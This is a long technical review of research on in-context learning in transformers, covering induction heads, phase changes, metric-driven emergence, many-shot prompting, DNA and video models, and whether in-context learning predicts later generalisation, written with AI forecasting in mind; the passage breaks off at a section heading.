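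| Position | Token | Information copied from the token before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zorvane | none |
| 2 | Pell | Zorvane |
| 3 | met | Pell |
| 4 | a | met |
| 5 | baker | a |
| 6 | . | baker |
| 7 | Zorvane | . |

The process takes two attention layers because the second uses information that the first copies. In the first layer, each position copies information about the token just before it, which fills the last column. In the second, position 7 compares its token, "Zorvane", with the entries in that column. It matches the entry at position 2, so the head reads the token there, "Pell", and raises the probability that "Pell" comes next.

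If the first name occurs several times with different surnames, the head gives each surname a probability roughly proportional to how often it followed the first name. Three cases of "Pell" and one of "Pike" would give probabilities of about 75% and 25%. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) calls this version a statistical induction head.

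Repeating a surname is much simpler than learning to label film reviews. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) suggests that some heads in larger models match tokens with similar meanings as well as identical tokens. Such a head could link a new glowing review to an earlier one and copy the earlier review's label, even if that label was "negative".

### The phase change in language models

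Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late in a text than early in it:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here $L_{500}$ is the average loss at the 500th token and $L_{50}$ the average loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the model gained more from the 450 tokens in between. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss 0.4 nats lower means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability.

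Early in training, the gain from in-context learning rose over a short period from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed and the training curve had a small bump in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form these heads, didn't show this change. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads formed as the gain rose, so other circuits that formed at the same time may have contributed.

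After this phase change, the score stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was similar in models of very different sizes. By this measure, in-context learning didn't improve with model size, although GPT-3's advantage from worked examples did grow with size.

Both measurements can be right. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 at the 50th token to 3.6 at the 500th, while a large model's falls from 2.8 to 2.4. Both have a score of −0.4, though the large model predicts better throughout. Olsson and colleagues noted that larger models seemed to get more information from the very beginning of a text, which the score leaves out. Also, predicting most tokens in ordinary text doesn't require working out a new task, so a model could become much better at few-shot tasks while its average loss hardly changed.

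The measure with a clear phase change stays constant across model sizes, while few-shot accuracy grows with size but shows no comparable phase change. Forecasters therefore can't combine the suddenness of the first with the growth of the second to predict a leap in larger models. Today's large language models presumably all went through this phase change early in training, which makes it a precedent for the threshold view but not evidence that another change is coming.

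### Why the change is abrupt

Gibson and colleagues use two-layer transformers trained on sequences of ten symbols to explain why the ability appears suddenly. Each sequence comes from a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability that one symbol follows another. There are $K$ such tables, and the model has to predict the next symbol without being told which table produced the sequence.

When $K$ is large, the model first learns to predict from how often each symbol has appeared, ignoring the order. Its loss then stays almost level for a long time, and finally drops steeply as the model starts to use an induction head to count which symbol follows which. This counting is the best possible method for a table the model was not trained on.

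A simplified version of the model has two numbers that account for the delay. $\delta$ is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous symbol, and $\beta$ is how strongly the second layer attends to positions where the copied symbol matches the current one. Copying and matching are each of little use without the other, so the early benefit depends roughly on the product $\beta\delta$, which is 0.01 when both are 0.1 and 1 when both are 1.

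On that approximation alone, training would have no reason to increase either number from zero. Gibson and colleagues found that slight regularities in the sequences push both upward at a steady rate:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

Here $t$ is training time, $N$ is the length of the sequences, $H_N$ is the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the tables. One regularity is that a symbol is slightly more likely than usual to reappear two steps later. Once $\beta$ and $\delta$ are near 1, the softmax in the attention layers quickly concentrates on the matching positions and the loss drops sharply.

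The weights therefore changed gradually, while performance changed abruptly. This fits the idea behind the threshold view that a method can be almost useless until all its parts are in place. Someone tracking the right two numbers would also have had plenty of warning before the jump in performance. But Gibson and colleagues could pick those numbers because earlier researchers had already described the induction head. Nobody has a comparable description of the stronger learner that the threshold view predicts.

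Timing is hard to predict even for this small circuit. In one form of training, Gibson and colleagues found that the wait before the drop grows roughly as $N/\log N$. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a different simplified transformer and task and found that the wait grows with the square of the context length. Going from 1,024 symbols to 2,048 would make the wait about 1.8 times as long under the first result and four times under the second.

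### A race between two circuits

With few tables, the same transformer develops a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. Write $s_i$ for the $i$th symbol. The circuit turns each neighbouring pair of symbols into a list of numbers, $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, and averages these lists over the sequence:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

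The average, $\varphi_n$, identifies which stored table produced the sequence. A later part of the network, $\psi$, combines it with the current symbol to give the prediction $\hat{\pi}_n$. To check this, the researchers took the average from a sequence made with one table and inserted it while the model read a sequence made with another. The model then used the first table for its predictions.

In this small model, separate circuits carry out task recognition and task learning, which the previous section distinguished by behaviour. The task-learning circuit, an induction head, forms abruptly, while the recognition circuit improves gradually. It first identifies tables from the frequencies of single symbols and later from pairs of symbols.

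The number of tables determined which circuit the model developed. Below about 94 tables, the model memorised them, and above that it formed an induction head. The boundary was sharp. Of 64 models trained at the boundary, differing only in their random starting points, some formed an induction head early and the rest still had none after 50,000 steps. Adding tables beyond the boundary did not make the head form any sooner.

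Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argued in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* that learning speed matters more than running out of room to memorise, the natural explanation and the one in Gwern's argument about storage space. On their account, the memorising and generalising circuits learn at different rates, and the faster one wins. Gibson and colleagues later tested this directly. Slowing the growth of the induction head without changing the model's design roughly doubled the number of tables needed for the induction head to win over memorisation. Speeding up memorisation, by telling the model which table was in use, raised the number about tenfold.

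Storage seems to set a second boundary, at about 7,000 tables. Between 94 and 7,000 tables, a model first generalises and then slowly switches to memorising. Above 7,000, it appears to keep generalising however long it trains, though the researchers estimated this limit from a trend. Below the limit, the time before memorising sets in is inversely proportional to the square of the distance to the limit, so a model trained on 6,000 tables should generalise for about four times as long as one trained on 5,000.

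Other features of the data matter besides variety. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters with labels. The models learned from context when the characters came in bursts and when there were many rare ones. Ordinary text has both features. An unusual surname may appear ten times in one news article and in none of the next thousand, so the article itself is the best source of information about the name.

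### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose the ability. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues kept training transformers after the models had learned to use the context. In-context learning often faded even though the loss was still falling, and the models came to rely on information stored in their weights instead.

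In 2025 Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in two-layer transformers and found that a hybrid strategy took over. The model used associations between characters and labels stored in its weights, but chose only among the labels present in the context. This strategy and in-context learning competed, but they also partly helped each other develop because they shared the model's second layer.

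Forecasters mainly need to know whether this happens in large language models. The result with 7,000 tables suggests it shouldn't if the training text contains more tasks than the model can store. That is plausible for language as a whole, but a company that trains a model at length on a narrow set of office tasks could be in the range where memorising eventually replaces generalising. A larger model can also store more, so the same data might keep a small model generalising but let a large one memorise. No experiment described here tests that in a leading model. The steady-growth view assumes that more training strengthens in-context learning, and these results show that the assumption depends on whether the training data remains varied enough.

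### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Language models acquire more than one circuit for using context. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows four skills during training, including copying and continuing a numbered list. In models that learned to copy, the skill appeared suddenly as two attention heads developed their attention patterns. Another task is to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Before the model learned to do this, the last token attended heavily to the wrong name, "John", and afterwards it attended mostly to "Mary".

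Models can also learn closely related skills at different times. In *Different simultaneous mechanisms for in-context recall have distinct learning dynamics*, transformers were given several interleaved processes and had to resume one when shown its label. They learned to do this long after they had learned the related task of predicting the second token. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) concludes that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms, and that general claims about it may not hold in every setting.

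Sudden gains in separate skills can add up to a gradual rise, which is consistent with the steady-growth view. *Emergent Capabilities* describes an earlier proposal by Michaud and colleagues that the smooth fall in language models' prediction error is the sum of many sudden gains in discrete skills.

Smooth overall progress therefore isn't evidence that each part grows smoothly, nor is a jump in one part evidence that the whole will jump. The threshold view depends on there being a skill that makes many others easier to acquire. Induction heads are the nearest known case, since so much use of context involves matching and copying, yet even their arrival left only a small bump in the training curve. *Emergent Capabilities* also found that larger models learned to continue numbered lists earlier in training on the same data. This shows that size made the jump happen earlier, not that size caused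 it.

### When the metric makes the jump

Growth across models is harder to read, because researchers usually compare finished models of a few sizes with a test score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many apparent jumps come from the choice of score. If an answer has $L$ tokens, all of which must be correct, and the model gets each one right with independent probability $p$, then

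$$\text{accuracy} = p^L$$

The table shows what this does to a model that improves steadily.

| Accuracy on each token | Accuracy on a 10-token answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In the right-hand column alone, the ability seems to be missing from the first two models and then to appear quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic with a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, similar jumps became gradual improvements. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score. This kind of scoring could account for part of GPT-3's rise from 27% to 67% on words with inserted punctuation. If the answers were three tokens long, accuracy per token would only have needed to rise from about 65% to 88%.

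This explanation doesn't cover the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues measured loss, which reflects every small improvement in probability, and still found abrupt changes. The comparison between model sizes could also miss changes like these. If every model goes through its phase change early in training, all the finished models will already have passed it, and a smooth curve through their scores won't show what happened during training.

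Sometimes the all-or-nothing score (the right-hand column of the table) is the one that matters. One wrong step in a ten-step payment procedure sends the money to the wrong place, so an employer will see this score. The critique does establish that a sudden rise in it needn't surprise anyone who has been measuring accuracy on each step (the left-hand column). But a forecaster has to know in advance which steps to measure, and nobody has a list of them for a task as loosely defined as learning a job.

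### More examples in the prompt

Longer context windows allowed researchers to study how the ability grows within a single prompt. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of worked examples. The model did considerably better than with a few examples on a wide range of tasks, including translation into languages with little written material. When sentiment labels were reversed, its accuracy started far below the level for ordinary labels but came close to it as examples were added. So examples can override even a strong prior from training, as Bayes' rule predicts if the prior probability of the reversed labelling is small but not zero. On some tasks, though, performance peaked and then declined as the prompt grew.

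Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, looked for an equation that covers both training and context. They tested versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights, using up to 511 examples. As long as the prompt fits in the context window, their equation is in essence

$$P = \left[1 - e^{-A(C/C_0)^{\alpha}}\right]\times\left[1 - e^{-B(n/n_0)^{\beta}}\right]$$

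where $P$ is performance, $C$ is the computing power spent on training and $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The other symbols are constants that they fitted separately for each task. Because the two brackets multiply, extra context does little for a model with too little training, and extra training does little for a model that lacks the information it needs.

The equation fitted well, with average errors of about 1 percentage point on arithmetic and 4 on common-sense questions. It also predicted the scores of five other models, mostly to within about 5 to 7 points, although it was off by 26 points for one small model on common-sense questions. The first few examples helped most, and adding more kept improving performance for longer on arithmetic than on common-sense questions or translation.

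This gives only limited support to the bounded view, because Montgomery and colleagues chose an equation in which both brackets level off at 1, and any score with a maximum of 100% has to level off somewhere. The fit shows that adding examples quickly stopped improving the scores of two models from 2023, but it doesn't show when this would happen with a stronger model or a harder task.

More recent models keep improving with more examples. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests whether example images can get a model to rely on what a picture shows when its training suggests another answer. In the Qwen3-VL family, which runs from 2 billion to 235 billion weights, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and the larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples. This matches the pattern in GPT-3, but in a different kind of model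 and on tasks where prior knowledge interferes.

### A model trained on DNA

If in-context learning depended on something specific to human language, results from language models would be weak evidence about learning in general. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA sequences. The models' training data contains no instructions or worked examples.

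The researchers wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight zeros and ones into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every digit. They replaced 0 and 1 with two randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2, and with two random digits for the Qwen3 language models. Each prompt contained 1 to 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new string. The model had to produce all eight symbols correctly.

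In both the Evo2 and Qwen3 families, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the Evo2 models with 7 billion and 40 billion weights got more than 40% right, and the largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion, got nearly 35%. Always guessing the most common output did worse and didn't improve with more examples, so the models must have been using the input.

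A straight line on this scale means that each doubling of the examples adds the same amount:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_2 n$$

Going from 1 example to 128 takes seven doublings, so the last 64 examples together add no more than the second example did by itself. This growth is regular and easy to extrapolate, but further improvement takes more and more examples. Under the threshold view, the opposite should happen, with later experience at some point helping more than earlier experience. The test isn't quite fair to that view, though, because all the examples illustrate a single rule and a model has no chance to use one lesson to find the next.

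The average could also hide sudden steps. A model might fail on a rule until it had enough examples and then solve it almost every time. With 100 rules of different difficulty, these steps would average out to a gentle slope. Breslow and colleagues ran only eight trials per rule for each number of examples, too few to trace the curve for any one rule with confidence.

Qwen3 kept improving as the models got larger, while Evo2 improved a good deal from 1 billion weights to 7 billion and hardly at all from 7 billion to 40 billion, even though the largest model had trained on nearly four times as much data as the middle one. Breslow and colleagues suggest that the ability may level off once a model is large enough, at least on tasks like these. Both families did worse on rules whose output depended on more of the input digits. When it depended on four digits, Qwen3 fell below 20% while Evo2 was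 still above 40%.

Evo2 probably outperforms Qwen3 because the prompts resemble its training data, which consists entirely of long sequences of the same four letters, and not because it learns better. Qwen3 got the simplest rule, copying the input unchanged, right in one trial out of eight, but its base models learn that rule easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Its scores were also far higher on any prompt that used actual zeros and ones, because its training data included such strings. A model's apparent ability to learn from context can thus depend heavily on whether the format is familiar.

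### Video and robots

Much of the work on other kinds of data uses models that developers trained specifically to learn from examples. Breslow and colleagues distinguish this trained ability from one that arises without anyone aiming for it, and they put many models that handle both images and text in the trained group. Some papers with "few-shot" in the title don't use in-context learning. The method in *Few-Shot Learning in Video Diffusion Models*, for instance, trains a small set of additional weights for each task.

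Video models may be an example of in-context learning that appears without being planned. *Video In-context Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave a model a demonstration clip and the start of another clip to continue. Its later version, *Video In-Context Learning: Autoregressive Transformers Are Zero-Shot Video Imitators*, reports that transformers trained only to predict video could carry the demonstrated action over to an unfamiliar scene. *Unifying Video Tasks via Spatiotemporal Analogy* (2026) instead trains a model for the ability deliberately, using analogies in which a pair of clips shows a change and the model has to make the same change to a new clip. The model generalised to 7 of 12 kinds of editing left out of its training. But when the new clip was in a format that the model associated with a familiar task, it sometimes ignored the demonstration and did that task, much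 as a small language model ignores reversed labels.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that context can improve a video model's performance without any examples. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a sketch of a ball above some ramps and asked them to generate a video showing which of three buckets it would land in. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and Google's Veo 3.1 was correct in 41.3% of cases. When an image editor first turned the sketch into a realistic photograph of a billiard ball and wooden shelves, the figure rose to 59.3%. Adding depth with unrealistic textures made little difference to most models.

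Veo 3.1 scored 18 points higher with photographs than with sketches, without any change to its weights. The photograph did not teach the model any physics, so this is closer to recognition than to learning. The gain affects how to read growth curves, because a forecaster who compared last year's score on sketches with this year's on photographs would see a jump caused by the change of image.

In-context learning is less advanced in robots. In late 2025, *Mitty* described attempts to use it for robot control as preliminary, held back by the cost of collecting data and the small range of tasks. The robotics system in *Cortex 2.0* (2026) learns to predict video as well as actions. Its developers call this a step towards a robot that can repeat a task after watching a short video of it, an ability they say they are still working on.

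*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) lists several methods that have achieved some imitation from context. One converts a demonstration into the positions of a few key points, which an ordinary language model can continue as text. Another trains a control model on sequences of demonstrations. But the paper also cites a 2026 result by Zhang and colleagues in which a single demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly. A robot may make hundreds of decisions during a task, so it has to work out which part of the demonstration applies at each moment, a problem that doesn't arise when classifying a film review with a single label.

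### A common path or a common cause

These results could mean that video models and robots will develop in-context learning through the same stages as language models, only later. If so, a forecaster could use the history of GPT-3 as a timetable for robots. The results could also mean that certain kinds of data produce the ability wherever they occur. In that case, GPT-3's history would not provide a timetable, because the pace would depend on what data people collect.

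Breslow and colleagues favour the explanation that a large model trained to predict any richly patterned data will learn to use its context. Evo2 combines attention with another kind of layer, so in-context learning doesn't require the standard transformer design. They accept, however, that DNA and language may share the statistical features that produce the ability. DNA is full of repeated sequences and recurring motifs, which matching and copying help a model predict.

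In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same kind of rule-learning task. They varied how diverse and how repetitive the training examples were, then tested whether the learners could apply the rule to new cases or only recall old ones. People and transformers responded very similarly. Brains and transformers share few mechanisms, so the similarity is easier to explain by the training examples than by a shared course of development.

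The evidence that different kinds of model develop the ability along a common path is weaker. In both DNA and language models, performance improves by a constant amount each time the number of examples doubles, but the effect of model size differs between them. Nobody has yet shown that Evo2 acquires induction heads, and Breslow and colleagues list the search for such circuits as future work. To establish a common path, researchers would need to follow DNA, video and robot models through training and find the same circuits forming in the same order.

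If in-context learning and broader generalisation both depend on varied training data, that would also explain why robots generalise poorly. Robot developers have few demonstrations covering few tasks, and in the experiments with symbol tables, models trained on such limited data memorised it. If this is the reason, robots could improve abruptly once their training data passes some level of variety. The timing would depend on how fast companies gather demonstrations, so progress in language models would be a poor guide to it.

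## Does better in-context learning predict better generalisation later?

If in-context learning is a precursor of broader generalisation, then among models of similar size and training, those that learn better from context should generalise better after further training. Researchers testing this on models of different sizes would have to control for size.

Write $r_{XY}$ for the correlation between in-context learning ($X$) and later generalisation ($Y$), and let $Z$ be model size. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

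$$r_{XY\cdot Z} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

Suppose model size has a correlation of 0.9 with in-context learning and 0.8 with later generalisation. If size were the only link between the two abilities, their correlation would be 0.72, and controlling for size would reduce it to 0. If the measured correlation were 0.85, controlling for size would leave about 0.5, which could still come from another common cause, such as better training data.

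### One model at many points in training

Researchers can hold most of these causes fixed by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved at different points in training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with two families of open models whose developers publish checkpoints, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion weights) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion). They used only checkpoints from the general training stage, when the text is in random order, so neighbouring checkpoints have been trained on the same kinds of text.

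They wrote six tests in which a shallow rule and a more general one lead to different answers.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Answer from the general rule | Answer from the shallow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Film reviews or other texts with swapped labels | The swapped label | The usual label |
| Repetitive answer | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then one that doesn't | The correct solution | 83 |
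| Successive answer | Additions and subtractions with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then 68 − 60 | 8 | 4 |
| Truthy answer | Claims that are obviously true or false, then a surprising one | Whether it is true | Whether it sounds true |
| Intuitive answer | A bat and a ball cost \$1.10, and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball; what does the ball cost? | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| Persona questions | 90 to 102 facts about a historical figure, without the name | Further facts about that person | Unrelated details |

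In the full arithmetic version of the successive test, the prompt has 32 solved problems with answers that count upwards. OLMo3-32B got 81% of the new problems right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each change took 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training up to that point. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping and found it in both model families and on all six tests.

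In the persona test, OLMo3-32B was given facts about Hitler and named him about 90% of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onwards. But its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as who his doctor was, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. OLMo3-7B sometimes looked steadier only because it kept following the shallow rule. For example, its accuracy on a letter-counting test with repeated answers stayed near 0% throughout training.

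Larger models used the general rule more often, which agrees with the earlier flipped-label experiments. This advantage disappeared among models trained with the same amount of computing power, so it may have come more from the extra computing power than from size itself. A rising average with large swings around it is consistent with the steady-growth view, but a test of a single checkpoint could have given either 81% or 0%.

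### Ruling out simpler explanations

Sampling error is too small to explain such swings. With 494 arithmetic problems, an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. Wen and colleagues also averaged over four random selections of worked examples, and the models' scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable through training.

The choice of metric could have exaggerated the changes. Most of the tests compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, so a slight shift in preference from the wrong answer to the right one on every question would raise a model's score from 0% to 100%. If this explained the changes, the gap between the two probabilities would change only a little, but Wen and colleagues measured that gap and found that it swung too.

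The weights can also bounce from side to side as training reduces the error. To test this, the researchers trained a checkpoint for one more step at various batch sizes and learning rates, and its answers barely changed. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints, which should cancel out much of the bouncing, reduced the hopping but didn't stop it. These checks are strong evidence against jitter from one step to the next, but weaker evidence against a slower oscillation, because one step covers a tiny part of the 20 billion tokens between neighbouring scores.

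Wen and colleagues suggest instead that circuits for shallow and general rules compete for limited capacity in the weights, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which circuits win. They didn't trace the circuits, so this remains a hypothesis. It resembles the competition between memorising and generalising in small transformers. But the text was shuffled, so neighbouring stretches differ only by chance, and the competition would have to be very close for such small differences to reverse the result.

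An experiment with selected training text gives the idea some support. The researchers took an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint and continued its training on three different selections of text. Randomly chosen text produced the usual hopping between the general and shallow rules on the arithmetic test. Text that had favoured one of the rules in the original training kept the model on that rule. The training text therefore seems to influence which rule the model uses, at least on this test. The experiment doesn't show that limited capacity is the reason.

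### What the better checkpoint did next

Wen and colleagues tested the precursor claim by training two OLMo3-32B checkpoints further. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens had done consistently well on their tests, and the one from 4.9 trillion had done consistently badly. They gave both the same extra training in mathematics, then evaluated them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The checkpoint that had done well scored 36.3%, and the other scored 29.8%.

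In a separate experiment, both checkpoints received general training on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples. The researchers then tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The better checkpoint was much more robust, scoring 53% against the other's 21%. It also generalised better than the final checkpoints from general training and from the stage after it.

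This is stronger evidence than a comparison between model sizes. The two checkpoints had the same design, number of weights and kinds of training text. The worse one had trained for longer, so extra training improving both abilities can't explain the result.

However, the main comparison involves only two checkpoints. If the tests had no predictive value, the checkpoint they favoured would still win one comparison half the time, and two independent comparisons a quarter of the time. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so a 6.5-point gap is a few dozen answers at most. Wen and colleagues sampled more checkpoints around these two, and the one from 4.5 trillion tokens remained the best. They also found mode-hopping in Apertus, but the results after further training come from OLMo3-32B.

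A checkpoint that does well on one dataset often does badly on another. With flipped labels, the correlation between checkpoints' scores on two collections of film reviews was only 0.43, and the correlation between their scores on sentiment and topic labels was close to zero. The researchers had to look for two checkpoints with consistent results, so the prediction may not work for a typical checkpoint. Correlations were higher in larger models, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with them.

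The six tests also don't measure in-context learning alone. A model has to follow its context to give the flipped labels, but resist a pattern in its context to get the subtraction right. A model that ignored the 32 solved problems could still do well on the subtraction test, and the bat-and-ball question comes with no examples. In all of the tests, a model does better by using the general rule when a shallow one is also available. A model that favours general rules might learn more from a mathematics course than one that favours surface patterns. In-context learning would then be one place where a broader tendency shows up, and not necessarily the source of later generalisation.

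Wen and colleagues looked for a sign of this tendency inside the model by measuring the complexity of its activations and training signals in several ways. When they chose the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with test performance ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. A random measure reached 0.4 under the same procedure, so none of the measures was a dependable indicator.

### Fifty models of the same size

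In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared many more models but used a narrower measure of later success. They made 50 versions of a 1-billion-weight model by continuing its training on 100 billion tokens with different training objectives and selections of text. They then fine-tuned each version, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task.

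For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of models, the study tested whether a score taken before fine-tuning predicted which one did better afterwards. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Score before fine-tuning | Picks the better model at common-sense reasoning | Picks the better model at questions with documents | Picks the better model at questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot common-sense reasoning | 57% | 57% | 53% |
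| Few-shot questions with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot questions from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |
| Predicting the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Filling in missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |

The few-shot score from prompts that included documents to read was a useful predictor on all three tasks, while the other two few-shot scores were close to guessing. It even predicted common-sense performance after fine-tuning better than the few-shot score on common-sense questions did. Perhaps the ability to use text in a prompt carries over to learning from fine-tuning, while a few-shot score on memory questions mostly reflects stored facts. Or the scores with documents may simply have separated the models more clearly.

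Models that were better at predicting the next token tended to do worse after fine-tuning, so using that skill to predict which models would do better was less accurate than guessing. Zeng and colleagues had deliberately varied the training objective, and some models were trained to fill in missing passages, which earlier research had linked to better fine-tuning. The objective is therefore a possible common cause of a model's few-shot score and its success after fine-tuning, even though every model was the same size.

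The few-shot score with documents was right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs whose final scores were furthest apart, where a prediction was least needed, but it was little better than a guess for the fifth whose final scores were closest. The 1,225 pairs are also not independent tests, since each model appears in 49 of them. The models were fine-tuned and tested on the same kinds of task, so the result is about adapting to a task, not generalising widely.

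A model that scores better before fine-tuning can even score worse afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), OLMo-1B kept improving on standard tests as it trained on more text. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers found that weight changes of the same size did more damage in models that had trained for longer. When they added random noise to the weights of small models, the harm also grew with the length of training.

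This could also explain the OLMo3 result, because the checkpoint that did well was the earlier of the two. But Springer and colleagues didn't see the problem in a model with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and OLMo3-32B is much larger. A stronger test would use several good and bad checkpoints that alternate over the course of training, so that neither group had trained for longer on average.

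### Forecasting an ability that has not appeared yet

Few-shot scores can't be used to forecast when models will succeed at a task if every available model still does no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that models fine-tuned on a task rise above chance earlier in general training, and that more fine-tuning examples move that point earlier still. They measured this shift and extrapolated from it to predict when a model would succeed with only a few examples in its prompt.

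Their method describes a score with a line that is flat at first and then rises:

$$\text{score} = A\max\bigl(E(D) - L,\ 0\bigr) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss in general training, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Snell and colleagues forecast few-shot performance by setting $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt.

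They fitted the curve using OpenLLaMA checkpoints with 3 billion weights, then checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted point was within 0.1 nats of the actual one. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict.

| Benchmark | Subject | Computing power needed for the ability, relative to the models used for the forecast |
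|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from weaker models often failed, sometimes badly. Even the best range is short compared with the jump between some models, since the largest GPT-3 model took about 13 times as much computing power to train as the next largest. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to a hard programming benchmark that Meta's Llama 2 models almost completely failed. They predicted that few-shot success would begin at around 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on.

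Models could learn these tasks through changes to their weights well before they could do them from a prompt. This order is the reverse of what the precursor claim would suggest.

The researchers also tried to move the starting point without fine-tuning the whole model. On MMLU, putting five examples in the prompt instead of none made no meaningful difference, and neither did training a short set of artificial activations to place before the prompt. A very restricted update to the weights moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. They note that hundreds or thousands of examples might have a larger effect. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there.

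### A shared cause can still make a good forecast

The Snell method works partly because models with the same loss tended to perform alike, whatever their size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, even if they differ in size or design. A lower loss could therefore raise both few-shot scores and later generalisation without either affecting the other.

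But loss can't be the whole explanation, because it looked stable in the OLMo3 models while their answers on the six tests swung back and forth. Lourie and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably as models grow, so it is easier to infer that two models with equal loss have equal ability than to predict what that ability will be.

Training data is another candidate. In experiments by Goddard and colleagues, transformers trained on a wider range of regression tasks learned a method that worked outside the training range. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for a simplified transformer's error when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. They used it to build a measure of how much of what the model learned about its training tasks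 is useful for the test tasks. The measure also predicted how well ordinary transformers learned in context. More varied training could help or hurt, depending on how closely the training and test tasks matched.

If broad, well-matched data improves both in-context learning and what a model gets from later training, in-context learning will predict later generalisation for as long as companies keep using such data. That may be enough for a forecaster. But the score on an in-context learning test might stop predicting later generalisation if a company raised it without broadening the rest of the model's training, for example by training the model directly on thousands of prompts with flipped labels.

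Wen and colleagues selected training text to favour the general rule. This experiment would be more informative if the researchers then gave the models the mathematics course. A higher GPQA score would show that the selection helped, but it wouldn't prove that in-context learning caused the gain, because the selected text might improve in-context learning and GPQA performance separately.

### The same facts in a prompt and in the weights

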